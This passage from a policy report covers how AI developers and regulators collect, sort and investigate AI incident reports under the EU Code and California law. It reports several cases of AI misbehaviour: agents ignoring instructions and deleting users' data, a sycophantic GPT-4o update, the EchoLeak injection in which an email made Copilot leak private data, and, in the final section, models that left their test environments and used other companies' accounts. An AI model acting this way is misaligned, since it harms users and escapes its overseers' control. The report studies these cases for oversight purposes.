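The choice of purpose affects most of the other choices in designing a reporting scheme. A scheme for learning works best if nobody gets punished, because it needs people to admit their mistakes, while a scheme for holding companies responsible needs names and penalties. Few systems do both well, so Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both aims may need two separate schemes. The AI Office enforces the law, so a downstream company that made a mistake may not want to tell it everything.

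Copying aviation's scheme doesn't guarantee similar results. American railways got a confidential scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

AI incident reporting could easily turn out more like reporting on the railways than in aviation. Aviation officials involved airlines and workers early when designing their scheme, and labour unions help to run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes. AI companies have few unions, compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Aviation incidents also happen within a single industry, whereas an AI incident could involve a hospital, a bank or a school.

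Even well-established systems for reporting drug side effects can miss most of them. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared the side effects people had reported with those that had occurred. In the median study, 94% had gone unreported.

Reporting of aircraft collisions with birds and other wildlife is close to the opposite extreme. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems receive reports of 91% of those involving commercial aircraft, even though such reporting is mostly voluntary. People can report nearly everything without a legal duty, at least when the event is obvious. A bird leaves a dent or feathers, and trained staff inspect the aircraft. A doctor treating a rash first has to suspect that a drug caused it, and a doctor treating a patient harmed by a chatbot's advice similarly has to suspect the chatbot.

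The bird reports came from at least 11 systems. Staff of the FAA's air traffic organisation supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added details to another 7% that other sources had also reported. Evidence of AI incidents is also spread across several parties, so a developer should try to hear from each of them.

### Making reports easier and safer

A contract is the most direct way for a developer to get reports from downstream companies. It could require a company to tell the developer within a day about any death or serious injury that might involve the model, and to save the conversation and record the model version. The deadline needs to be short because the Code allows as little as two days for the most urgent reports. Drug companies have similar agreements with the partners who sell their medicines.

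But a contract doesn't make a company notice harm, and an app company that fears a lawsuit may interpret "might involve the model" as narrowly as it can. It would have more reason to report if the developer promised to help with the investigation and not to cut off its access over an honest report. Contracts are much less useful for models that anyone can download, because the developer may not know who has a copy.

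Members of the public should only have to describe what happened, and staff should handle the legal classification. California asks people to explain on its form why the event meets a legal definition. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center, by contrast, gives people a single place to report oil spills, railway accidents and other emergencies, and passes each report to the right agency. The AI Office could do the same with its three tools. It already refers some complaints to national authorities if the sender agrees.

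A form can also be too short. A report that "the chatbot gave dangerous advice" is quick to write, but an investigator needs the product's name, the date and preferably the conversation. With the user's consent, a "report" button inside the app could attach these automatically, so the user would only have to describe the harm.

Anonymity helps people who fear reprisals, but it can stop investigators from asking for missing evidence. The Commission's whistleblower tool partly solves this with an inbox where people can answer questions without giving their names. Downstream companies are harder to keep anonymous. If only one customer uses a model to answer questions about insulin, the developer will guess who complained.

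SB 53 gives some employees stronger protection. It bans retaliation against those who report serious dangers, and it requires large developers to let them report anonymously inside the company and to update them monthly on the investigation. But these rules cover only employees whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents. A customer-support worker who reads a message about a death would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

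The monthly updates are meant to reassure people that their reports won't be ignored. There is less evidence that feedback increases reporting than there is for confidentiality. Aviation's scheme regularly sends out information about reported hazards, but it also offers immunity, so its success doesn't show how much the feedback contributes. Some railway companies left their scheme, which at least suggests that people stop reporting when they see no results.

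Researchers who test models face a different risk, because their work can look like misuse. Someone checking whether a chatbot will explain how to make a poison has to ask it, and the developer may ban their account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue or ban people who do such research in good faith and follow rules on disclosure. This promise is a small burden for a developer, but the developer needs a way to tell researchers from people who intend to make the poison.

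Paying for reports attracts people who look for flaws, but also people who only want the money. The maintainers of curl, a free program that transfers data across the internet, stopped paying for reported flaws in January 2026 after a flood of worthless reports, many of them written by AI. Paying for reports of harm would be riskier, because a claimed injury is harder to check than a claimed software flaw. A developer could instead pay for useful evidence, such as a complete conversation that it can confirm from its own records.

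### A mixture of duties and invitations

Dixon and Frase propose combining three kinds of reporting. Companies would have to report certain incidents and could voluntarily report others. Members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups could report incidents through a separate, easy-to-use channel. Everyone would send their reports to an independent body, such as a government agency or professional association, and answer the same basic questions so that analysts could compare the reports.

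The proposal also includes an independent board to investigate significant incidents, like the one that examined Waymo's encounter with a school bus in Austin. Dixon and Frase suggest that AI systems could carry something like an aircraft's flight recorder to save technical details when an incident happens. Without one, even a prompt report could arrive after a company had deleted the relevant logs.

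Hospital data support keeping a voluntary route alongside the duty. Wei and Heim cite a study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A duty limited to deaths and serious injuries would miss nearly all of these incidents, including mistakes that could kill a patient if repeated. But requiring companies to report every such mistake would take up a great deal of their time.

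Dixon and Frase left the definition of a reportable incident for later work, though SB 53 has since shown that this is the hardest part of the design. They also wanted one national framework because American states had adopted different rules for hospitals, which made the data hard to combine. AI laws in California, New York and Illinois could cause the same problem unless the states share questions and definitions.

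### The cost of more reports

Easier reporting would bring in many weak reports. If a chatbot has 100 million users and one in a thousand complains each year, staff will receive 100,000 complaints, or about 270 a day. Most will probably be about wrong answers, slow service or billing. Staff must find any possible death among them and may have only a few days to report it. Wei and Heim warn that ordinary product complaints can overwhelm a reporting system, so it needs a threshold low enough to catch new hazards but high enough to keep the number of reports manageable.

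Some reports will be malicious. A competitor could invent an injury, or a customer in a dispute over fees could threaten to file a complaint. Requiring a name, as the AI Office does for complaints, should discourage some of this, but it will also discourage some honest people. A developer can accept anonymous reports and look for supporting evidence before it acts against anyone, but it should still read any report of a death promptly.

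Reports also contain private information, often about someone other than the sender. A mother reporting her son's conversations with a chatbot may send the developer his medical history and his friends' names. A developer should collect only the information it needs, limit who can read it and avoid using it to train models. Reports about security flaws can also contain details that could help an attacker.

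Confidentiality protects the people involved but also keeps other developers from learning about the danger. California's closed files could hold a report of a fault that exists in several companies' models. The annual summary won't name anyone, and it may be too general for another developer to recognise the problem. NASA's practice of removing names and sharing the lesson would help, though a rare illness or an unusual product can identify someone even without a name.

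## Sorting reports by machine: relevance, duplicates and severity

A developer that receives 100,000 complaints a year and reviews social media posts, news and research papers has more text than its staff can read. Software can remove irrelevant items, group reports that describe the same event and estimate how serious each event was. In tests so far, it has been much better at finding and grouping relevant reports than at judging severity.

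### Why a good filter raises so many false alarms

In *Scheming in the wild*, a search of X left 183,420 posts after a first screening, and a stronger model gave 895 of them a high score. Suppose those 895 were the only real cases, and that a new filter catches 95% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other posts.

| | Real cases | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 895 | 182,525 |
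| Flagged | 850 | 1,825 |
| Not flagged | 45 | 180,700 |

Only 850 of the 2,675 flagged posts are real, or about 32%. The filter wrongly flags just 1% of irrelevant posts, but there are so many of them that these errors outnumber the real cases. If there were only 90 real cases, fewer than one in 20 flagged posts would be real. This matters for serious incidents, which are probably much rarer than cases of agents ignoring an instruction.

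A second filter can help a lot. If it keeps 95% of the real cases and only 5% of the false ones, 808 real cases and 91 false ones remain, so 90% of the flags are right. But the two filters together miss 87 real cases, up from 45 with the first filter alone. The 90% figure also depends on the second filter making different mistakes from the first. The first filter wrongly flagged all 1,825 false cases, so they may be hard for any filter. If the second filter also flagged half of them, slightly fewer than half of the remaining flags would be right.

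For the news collection RiskNet, Zhang and colleagues tested their own two filtering stages. Their list of AI keywords matched 9,138 of 9,561 reports from the AIID and AIAAIC, or 96%. A language model then sorted 2,000 articles about AI that people had also labelled, and found 97% of those about AI risks.

The paper gives the model's precision as 95.5%, but its detailed results, apparently for the same 2,000 articles, imply about 89%, because the model flagged 656 articles and was right about 583. The 95.5% matches the model's accuracy, which is the share of all 2,000 articles that it sorted correctly.

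The 89% precision would fall if relevant cases were rarer. In that sample, 600 of the 2,000 articles concerned AI risks, and the model wrongly flagged 73 of the other 1,400. With the same error rates, it would flag about 870 real cases and 9,500 false ones among the 183,420 posts, a precision of 8%. A developer therefore has to measure precision separately for each source it searches.

The model also had more trouble telling reports of specific events from general discussion. It found 147 of the 193 event reports (76%), with 16 false alarms. Zhang and colleagues accepted the misses because vague reports are hard to group. A developer looking for reports of deaths should accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer reports.

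### What a missed case costs

Suppose the developer loosens the first filter so that it catches 99% of real cases but wrongly flags 5% of irrelevant posts. It finds about 36 more real cases, but staff must read about 7,300 more irrelevant posts. At two minutes a post, each extra case takes almost seven hours to find. That much staff time is reasonable if the case may involve a death, but not if it involves a deleted folder.

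A person should read an item if the chance that it is a real case, multiplied by the harm of missing that case, outweighs the effort of reading it. For example, if missing a death is as bad as wasting 1,000 reviews, someone should read every item with more than a one in 1,000 chance of describing a death. The filter therefore needs a lower threshold for items that mention a death, a hospital or a power cut than for complaints about lost files.

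Missed cases are also hard to count. In the example, the first filter rejects 180,745 posts, and 45 of them are real cases. A random sample of 1,000 rejected posts would contain an average of 0.25 real cases, so most samples would contain none and the filter would appear to miss nothing. Testing the filter on known incidents, as Zhang and colleagues did with their keywords, is more practical. But recorded incidents are probably easier to recognise than those a developer has yet to find.

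### Recognising the same event in different words

Two reports of one event may have few words in common. The AIID's title for the accident at Amazon's New Jersey warehouse mentions a robot and bear spray, while a local headline mentions bear repellent but no robot. Software can match such reports by comparing their *text embeddings*, which are lists of numbers like the ones AIM uses to represent meaning. Embedding models are trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings.

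The cosine similarity of two lists, a and b, is

(a · b) / (length of a × length of b).

The top line means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. Real embeddings are long, but two numbers are enough to show the method. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top line is 12 + 12 = 24. Each list has a length of √(9 + 16) = 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. Two lists that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the top line is 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0.

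*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on matching new reports to existing incidents, which AIID editors do by hand. The test used a copy of the database from October 2024, with 3,805 reports on 815 incidents. For each of 475 test reports, the software ranked the incidents by their similarity to the report.

| Method | Right incident in the top three |
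|---|---|
| Matching words (a standard method called BM25) | 58.4% |
| Matching words, with extra search phrases from a language model | 70.4% |
| Two models that compare a pair of texts directly | 51.3% and 66.6% |
| Three embedding models | 97.4% to 98.2% |

The best embedding model scored 98.2% when given each report's title and text, but only 77.2% when given titles alone. A developer that stores only headlines would therefore lose much of the model's benefit.

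The comparison gives the embedding models some advantage, because Russo and colleagues had trained them on other AIID reports, probably including some about the same incidents, whereas word matching had no such training. In another test, they trained the best model on growing batches of reports, oldest first. It put the right incident in the top three for 92.1% of reports after the smallest batch and 95.3% after the largest, with a dip to 88.3% in between.

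A bigger limitation is that every test report belonged to an incident already in the database. The software ranks existing incidents even when a report describes a new one, and the researchers didn't test whether it could recognise a new incident. An editor can reject all of the top three matches, but software working alone needs a threshold below which it creates a new incident.

### How the threshold changes the count

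Suppose a developer has four reports. A and B are news stories about an agent that deleted a clinic's records, C is a lawsuit over the same deletion, and D is a lawsuit over a different deletion, so the reports should be grouped into two incidents. The similarity score is 0.80 between A and B, 0.60 between B and C, and 0.50 between C and D. Every other pair scores below 0.40.

| Similarity needed for a match | Incidents if one match is enough to join a group | Incidents if a report must match the whole group |
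|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.55 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.45 | 1 | 2 |

The same four reports can produce any count from one to four, and even a correct count can come from grouping the reports wrongly. At 0.45, the stricter rule gives the correct count of two incidents, but it wrongly groups the two lawsuits together.

If a report can join a group by matching just one report in it, wrong matches can link unrelated reports across a large collection. When Zhang and colleagues tried this rule, they got a single "incident" with more than 260,000 reports. RiskNet has 264,776 reports of specific events in total. They then required each report to match every other report in its group. On a test set with 351 real incidents, this stricter rule produced 476 groups, 36% too many.

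The groups were still fairly accurate, with an average overlap score of 0.895. The researchers paired each real incident with at most one group, then divided twice the number of shared reports by the incident's report count plus the group's. For example, an incident with four reports, paired with a group that contains three of them and nothing else, scores 6/7, or 0.86.

If RiskNet splits events across its whole dataset as often as it did in the test, its 54,386 incidents represent about 40,000 separate events. The true figure could be quite different, because the test reports came from the AIID and AIAAIC, while two thirds of RiskNet's event reports come from a Chinese news collection.

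The software was much worse at judging single pairs. Only 51% of the pairs it matched described the same event. The stricter rule stops many of these errors from putting a report in the wrong group, since a report would need several false matches to join a group of several reports. But one false match is enough to join two single reports, and developers have the least other evidence in those cases.

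The search of X also needed corrections. Its software reduced the 895 posts to 809 groups and then to 690, and a final review raised the count to 698. One group that the review split contained posts about Claude deleting data from six users, who had lost different things, such as a database and a Downloads folder. The paper lists Claude Opus 4.6 among its software under "manual review", so a model seems to have done at least part of that review.

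### Scoring how bad an incident was

Sidhu and colleagues note that there is still no standard way to classify AI incidents. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how the MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies them. For each AIID incident, the tool sends Anthropic's Claude Sonnet one request for a summary, a list of harms, and the type and cause of the risk, and another for a severity score in each of ten categories, such as physical harm, financial loss and privacy. The scoring request includes only the list of harms, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to wrong scores. The model also writes a short reason for each decision so that people can trace its mistakes.

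The scores ran from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"), according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*. Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had scores that differed from a person's by one or two points. A few differed by more, in some cases because the reports were thin or contradicted each other.

People also disagree about severity. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts separately rated 10 incidents using the same instructions as the eight models. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Several of the models agreed with the experts' final joint ratings at least as well as the experts had initially agreed with each other. Because the experts agreed so little, this is weak evidence that a model's severity scores are right.

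The experts and models also assigned each incident to a risk level under the AI Act, from minimal to unacceptable. The level depends on the kind of system and how people use it, not on how much harm it caused, so a minimal-risk system could still contribute to a death. Four of the eight models did worse than chance at this task. After MIT added five clarifications to the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the experts' level of agreement on all five of the tracker's classifications. But MIT wrote the clarifications using the same 10 incidents, so the model may do worse on others. RiskNet's model, which had special training for the task, got the risk level right only 54% of the time.

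A short news item often lacks the facts needed to score severity. After the Amazon accident, one headline reported 24 workers in hospital, and another reported 54 treated and one in critical condition. Anyone scoring the accident that day would have had to choose a number without knowing whether the worker in critical condition would survive. A story about a biased hiring tool may not include the number of people affected. Scores also aren't comparable across categories, as Mylius acknowledges, so a 4 for privacy doesn't mean the same as a 4 for physical harm.

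### Counting one kind of harm instead

The SORT framework, from *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, requires an analyst to define the *subject* at risk, the *opportunity* for harm, the *risk event* to count and the *timeframe* before counting anything. One of its questions is how many crashes involving injury or property damage self-driving vehicles have per million miles on American public roads in a year. The framework avoids severity scores.

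The analyst then estimates harm and use separately. Companies reported 537 such crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven grew from 57 million miles to 187 million, so crashes per mile fell by about 42%. In the framework, this trend is "mitigating" because use is growing and harm per use isn't. A trend is "escalating" if harm per use rises and use doesn't fall, "concentrating" if use falls but harm per use doesn't, and "receding" if harm per use falls and use doesn't rise. If the evidence is too weak, the trend is "unclassifiable".

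A language model searches the AIID for incidents that fit the question. The researchers compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's choices with those of three people on the crash question and four people on a question about chatbots and self-harm. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Question | Between people | Between the model and people |
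|---|---|---|
| Self-driving crashes | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Chatbots and self-harm | 0.68 | 0.81 |

These figures come from one run of one model with very few raters. One rater's answers matched the model's perfectly on the chatbot question, and the researchers suspect this rater may have seen the model's labels. On the narrower question of whether a crash had caused injury or damage, agreement was 0.51 between the model and people, compared with 0.80 between people.

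The model was much less useful for estimating how many people an incident had harmed. It estimated a total of 10,014 to 110,025 cases from the 12 matching chatbot records for 2025. Nearly all of these came from two records about general patterns, one based on OpenAI's figures for users who show signs of suicidal thoughts. The total for 2024 was two, so a chart of these numbers would show at least a 5,000-fold increase.

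### Which decisions need a person

Software can safely discard reports that are very unlikely to matter, as long as staff keep testing it on known incidents. It can also suggest which reports describe the same event. A person should check before the developer closes a report of serious harm as a duplicate, because wrongly merging two reports can hide a second victim, for instance when two users of the same chatbot die in the same month. Wrongly separating two reports only means that staff investigate the same event twice.

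Assessing severity needs a person more than the other tasks do, but software can still gather the relevant facts. Mylius found more disagreement in categories that depend on a report's wording than in those that depend on numbers. A developer could therefore ask a model whether anyone died, went to hospital or lost power, and have it quote the supporting sentence. Staff could then use those answers, rather than a score from 1 to 5, to decide whether the event might be a serious incident.

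Disagreement between models can help a developer choose which reports its staff should read. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three language models classify 6,639 incidents and treated full agreement as a sign of confidence. A developer could send its staff every report that the models classify differently. It should also have them check some unanimous decisions, because models with similar training may make the same mistake.

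An earlier paper, *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), advised using language models only to support human work. In its test, the models' agreement with people classifying AI security incidents was about 0.55, while the people's agreement with each other averaged 0.71. Models have improved a great deal since then, but MIT's 10 incidents are too few to show that models can now judge severity alone.

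### How a new model can create a false trend

A small change in a filter can have a large effect on the incident count. In the example with 183,420 posts, a new version that wrongly flagged 1.5% of irrelevant posts instead of 1% would add about 910 false cases, more than all the real cases. If nobody checked the flags, the number of incidents would seem to rise by a third even if the real number had stayed the same.

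The same can happen with severity. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* reports that incidents with moderate or severe harm in several categories almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. That comparison depends on scores from a language model, and MIT describes the tracker's trends as only indicative. Mylius's tool used "the latest version" of Claude Sonnet, so the model could have changed without anyone editing the tool. According to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), a newer export of the data uses a different scale, which runs from 0 to 5 and gives separate scores for direct, indirect and inferred harm. Anyone who combined the old and new scores could mistake the change of scale for a change in severity.

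In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such choices lead researchers to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies with 18 language models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. Mistakes were most common when a result was close to the threshold for statistical significance, so a slight rise in incidents deserves more suspicion than a large one. Newer models may do better, but high accuracy didn't remove the problem in this study.

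An unchanged model can also produce a false trend if the mix of incidents it rates changes. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) explains that labelling errors bias a comparison when they are related to what is being compared. Suppose a model tends to overrate the severity of incidents involving agents. As these incidents make up more of the news, average severity will seem to rise even if each kind of incident is as harmful as before.

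Human labels are the best check on this. Baumann and colleagues found that using 100 human labels and no model labels kept false positives to about 10%, compared with 30–40% when they combined human and model labels without correction. A developer could have staff label a random sample from each year and see whether the trend appears there too, though a small sample can easily miss a real change.

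Before switching models, the developer should also run the old and new models on the same reports, then reclassify earlier years with the new one. Suppose the old model found 100 severe incidents last year and the new one finds 150 this year. If the new model also finds 150 in last year's reports, the number of severe incidents found has not increased. MIT plans to reclassify the whole AIID in this way and to set aside some human-reviewed incidents for testing.

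## Confirming that a model was involved, and what developers and regulators then do

After software sorts the incoming reports, a developer's staff have a shorter list of possible serious incidents. To confirm one, they must find out which model and version was involved, what it produced, and whether the harm would probably have happened without it. The developer's own records may show the model, version and output, but they rarely show whether the harm would have happened anyway.

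### What an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the information that would help explain why an agent caused harm: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent used, such as a browser or a bank account. Most of the list applies to chatbots too. The last row of this table goes beyond the paper, which focuses on the agent's behaviour.

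| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Which model and version? | Log entries with times and version numbers, and a record of changes to the system | The developer, or the company whose product ran the model |
| What did it produce? | All inputs and outputs, including hidden instructions and results from tools | The developer, the product's maker, sometimes the user |
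| Why did it produce that? | The model's written reasoning, logs from safety filters, the settings, and access to the same version | The developer |
| Would the harm have happened anyway? | Medical or police records, witnesses, and other advice the person had | Doctors, police, the victim or the family |

A product's name doesn't identify which version of the model someone used. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o overly flattering, and later withdrew the update. Two people who used GPT-4o a week or two apart that spring could have had quite different conversations about the same delusion. OpenAI had trouble explaining the change, but suspected that several adjustments, each of which had looked beneficial, had caused the problem in combination.

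The fault may also lie outside the model. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a company adds to every conversation. Users don't normally see these instructions, so someone with only a screenshot might have blamed the model's training.

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, one of the Copilot flaws, to show how much public accounts leave out. An attacker could hide instructions in an email that made Copilot reveal private data. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's request, or it may have recognised them as someone else's and followed them anyway. The two explanations call for different fixes, but the public advisories don't show which is right. An investigator would need the email, Copilot's intermediate steps and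 reasoning, and a record of how Microsoft changed its defences. The AIID, AIM and AVID don't systematically collect this kind of evidence.

### Would the harm have happened anyway?

AIID editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A developer can ask the same question with better evidence, such as the chat log. Suppose a patient ends up in intensive care after taking four times the safe dose of a painkiller, and the family blames a chatbot. If the log shows that the chatbot recommended that dose in answer to an open question, there is a strong case that it contributed to the overdose. If the patient first wrote that they had already taken the tablets, the chatbot didn't cause the overdose, but a reassuring answer might have delayed treatment. If the chatbot gave the correct dose and told the patient to call a doctor, it probably played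 no part.

Without a log, the developer can ask the same version of the model the same question repeatedly. If the model recommends the dangerous dose in three of 100 attempts, the family's account is plausible but still unproven. Even 100 safe answers wouldn't rule out a dangerous one, because a model that gave the dangerous answer 1% of the time would still give only safe answers in 100 independent attempts about 37% of the time (0.99^100). The doctors who asked ChatGPT about bromide had to guess which version their patient had used, but a developer could use the right version with the original settings, such as the "temperature", which controls how much the answers vary.

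Many serious cases have several causes. The man who blew up a Cybertruck in Las Vegas, for example, might have found the same information with a search engine. An investigator should also assess the model's role in each harm separately. For the manic patient in London, the chatbot's link to his refusal of medication was clearer than its link to his illness.

A developer shouldn't wait for this test before reporting, because the Code requires only a suspicion "with reasonable likelihood", a standard that could be much lower than "probably". The stricter test is more useful later, when engineers decide what to fix.

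### When the logs can't be found

Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its rules, and otherwise as the law required. If newspapers reported a death six weeks after the last conversation, a company with that policy might have no record of the conversations left to search. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered some approved customers agreements under which the developer normally stores nothing.

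The researchers suggest that developers keep full logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation requires it. They also suggest keeping logs longer for riskier uses, such as agents that make purchases, and limiting who can have an agreement that nothing is stored. Longer storage increases the privacy risk for everyone else, because a thief who broke in would find more private conversations.

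The log is harder to find when someone used the model through another company's product. A ChatGPT user who reports a fault can include a conversation ID, which lets OpenAI find the log. A customer of a pharmacy's app probably has no such ID, so the model's developer needs the pharmacy to supply the time of the conversation and, if possible, the request ID. If the model was a downloaded copy, the developer has to ask whoever ran it for the log, and that person or company may have trained the model further.

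Privacy law also limits what a developer can keep and share. EU data-protection law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, and people can often have their data deleted. Removing names doesn't fully solve this. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which people recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data. But the law lets a company keep data it needs to meet a legal duty or deal with a legal claim. A developer that receives a credible report of a death should therefore immediately stop the automatic deletion of the relevant account, even if it can't yet confirm the report.

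### When the ten days start

The Code's ten days for reporting a death start when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and that date can be hard to determine. Suppose the following happens:

- On 1 March, a newspaper reports a death without mentioning a chatbot.
- On 5 March, the family's lawyer names the developer's chatbot, and the developer's press office sees the statement.
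- On 9 March, the developer finds the account and reads the conversation.

The newspaper story doesn't start the ten-day reporting period, because nothing in it indicates that the developer's model was involved. The report is due by 15 March if the lawyer's statement made the developer aware, or by 19 March if the developer became aware only when it found the account.

The text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, could support the later date. The developer need only suspect a causal link between the model and the death, but the ten days start when it becomes aware of the model's "involvement". It could argue that on 5 March it had only an allegation. Counting from 5 March is safer, since a family's lawyer may well have the phone with the conversation on it. The developer would also lose little by reporting on 15 March, because the first report can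 be incomplete.

Both dates assume that somebody at the company saw the lawyer's statement on the day it was made. If nobody saw it until 12 March, the developer could claim that the deadline was 22 March. If nobody ever saw it, the ten days might never start, so the deadline by itself gives companies a reason not to look for such statements.

Measure 9.1 partly corrects this, because a company that ignored the news would break its commitment to review outside sources even if it never missed a deadline. But without a schedule for that review, the AI Office would find it hard to prove that a week's delay was a breach. It could also cite a recital in which signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and argue that an interpretation protecting deliberate ignorance hardly serves that aim.

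The AI Office could close the gap by treating a developer as aware from the day a reasonable search would have found the report, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. For example, guidance could say that the ten days begin two working days after a national newspaper names the developer's chatbot in connection with a death. Companies would then argue about what a reasonable search includes, and small ones would struggle to search in every language. The rule could also lead companies to file reports based on rumours. Limiting it to deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure would reduce these problems.

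A developer that wants to know whether its model played a part in a death has its own reason to investigate quickly. If the last conversation took place on 26 February and the company deletes logs after 30 days, the evidence will be gone around 28 March. If the company first looked in April, it could neither confirm nor rule out the model's involvement.

### What each report must contain

Measure 9.2 of the Code lists nine kinds of information. The initial report must include the first seven, as far as the developer knows them:

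1. the start and end dates of the incident, or the best estimates;
2. the harm, and the victim or group affected;
3. the chain of events that led to the incident;
4. the model involved;
5. a description of the available material on the model's involvement;
6. what the developer has done or intends to do, if anything;
7. what it recommends that the authorities do, if anything.

The other two require more investigation. One is a root cause analysis, which describes the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them, and any safeguards that failed or someone got around. The other covers related patterns from the developer's monitoring, such as near misses. Intermediate reports update the initial report and add whatever the developer has learned about these two. The final report must cover all nine.

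A developer that lacks some of the information must say so in the report. On 15 March, the developer in the example could give the date of the death, the lawyer's allegation and the name of the chatbot, and state that it had not confirmed the account or version. A developer can redact anything that other EU law prohibits it from sharing, and the level of detail should match the severity of the incident.

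Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the developer has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The developer therefore has considerable control over when the 60 days for the final report start, though it must keep sending updates until then. It must keep its documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later.

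The Commission's template for these reports dates from early November 2025 (MLex, *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, 2025). Sidhu and colleagues compared the Commission's approach with frameworks from the OECD and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group. The Commission at first asks only what went wrong and the likely cause, while the OECD asks from the start whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and whether people relied on it too much or misused it.

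The Commission also asks for the date of detection, separately from the start and end of the incident. That date could help the AI Office judge when a developer became aware. It is less clear whether the end date means the day the harm stopped or the day the company fixed the system. Sidhu and colleagues propose that companies mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. They also note that the Commission's questions about impact focus on users, which fits poorly with an incident like a shooting, where the victims may never have used the chatbot.

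### What companies say they do

None of the 11 developers in Sidhu and colleagues' July 2026 survey of monitoring policies appears to mention reviewing the news, social media, research papers or incident databases. The survey covers public safety and security frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. It has no category for outside sources, and its summaries of each company's policy don't describe such a review.

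| Practice | Companies that explicitly describe it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Bug bounties | 8 |
| Channels for reporting problems | 6 |
| Tracing a model's use or output downstream | 2 |
| Reviewing news, posts, papers or incident databases | 0 in the survey's summaries |

The two companies in the third row are Microsoft, which offers its customers tools to monitor their AI applications, and NVIDIA, which describes watermarks that identify AI-made output. With either measure in place, the developer might still not learn that a customer's product had hurt someone.

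Some developers may search even though the count was zero. The researchers read only public documents, and warn that these don't show everything companies do internally. OpenAI and Anthropic do respond to some outside reports. But the public can't tell from these frameworks how often a developer searches, in which languages, or who decides what to do with the results.

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, looked for company frameworks for reporting serious incidents and found no information about any at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. For the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, it pointed to national rules that require companies to remove unlawful AI-generated content and report it to the authorities. Those rules mainly concern content, so they might not cover an AI agent that deletes a hospital's files.

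Some developers gave the institute more detail about what they do once they know of a problem. OpenAI described formal response plans with thresholds for escalation, and on-call staff. Z.ai listed a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster and the ability to return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours. These arrangements can limit the harm after someone reports a problem, but they don't help a company notice it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed to share information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. The institute found it unclear how this works in practice.

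Companies describe many of their other safety practices publicly. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared documents from more than a dozen companies with the Code's third draft. It found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the draft's safety and security measures, but did not judge whether any company complied. This comparison and the institute's check predate the start of EU enforcement in August 2026, so companies may have written new procedures since.

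### The agents that left their test environments

The OpenAI and Anthropic cases of July 2026 show how much information a developer's own records can contain and how easily staff can overlook it. OpenAI learned that the attack was its own through contact with Hugging Face, but it says that its security team also discovered unusual activity internally. Both can be true, because staff can see that an agent is behaving oddly without knowing whose systems it has entered. OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

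One day before OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion, it described another incident, in which it paused an unreleased model that had left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports both disclosures. OpenAI then searched more widely and found that its models had used a small number of accounts on other companies' services. It said it would keep notifying the owners of those services. It also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour.

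Anthropic started looking because of OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
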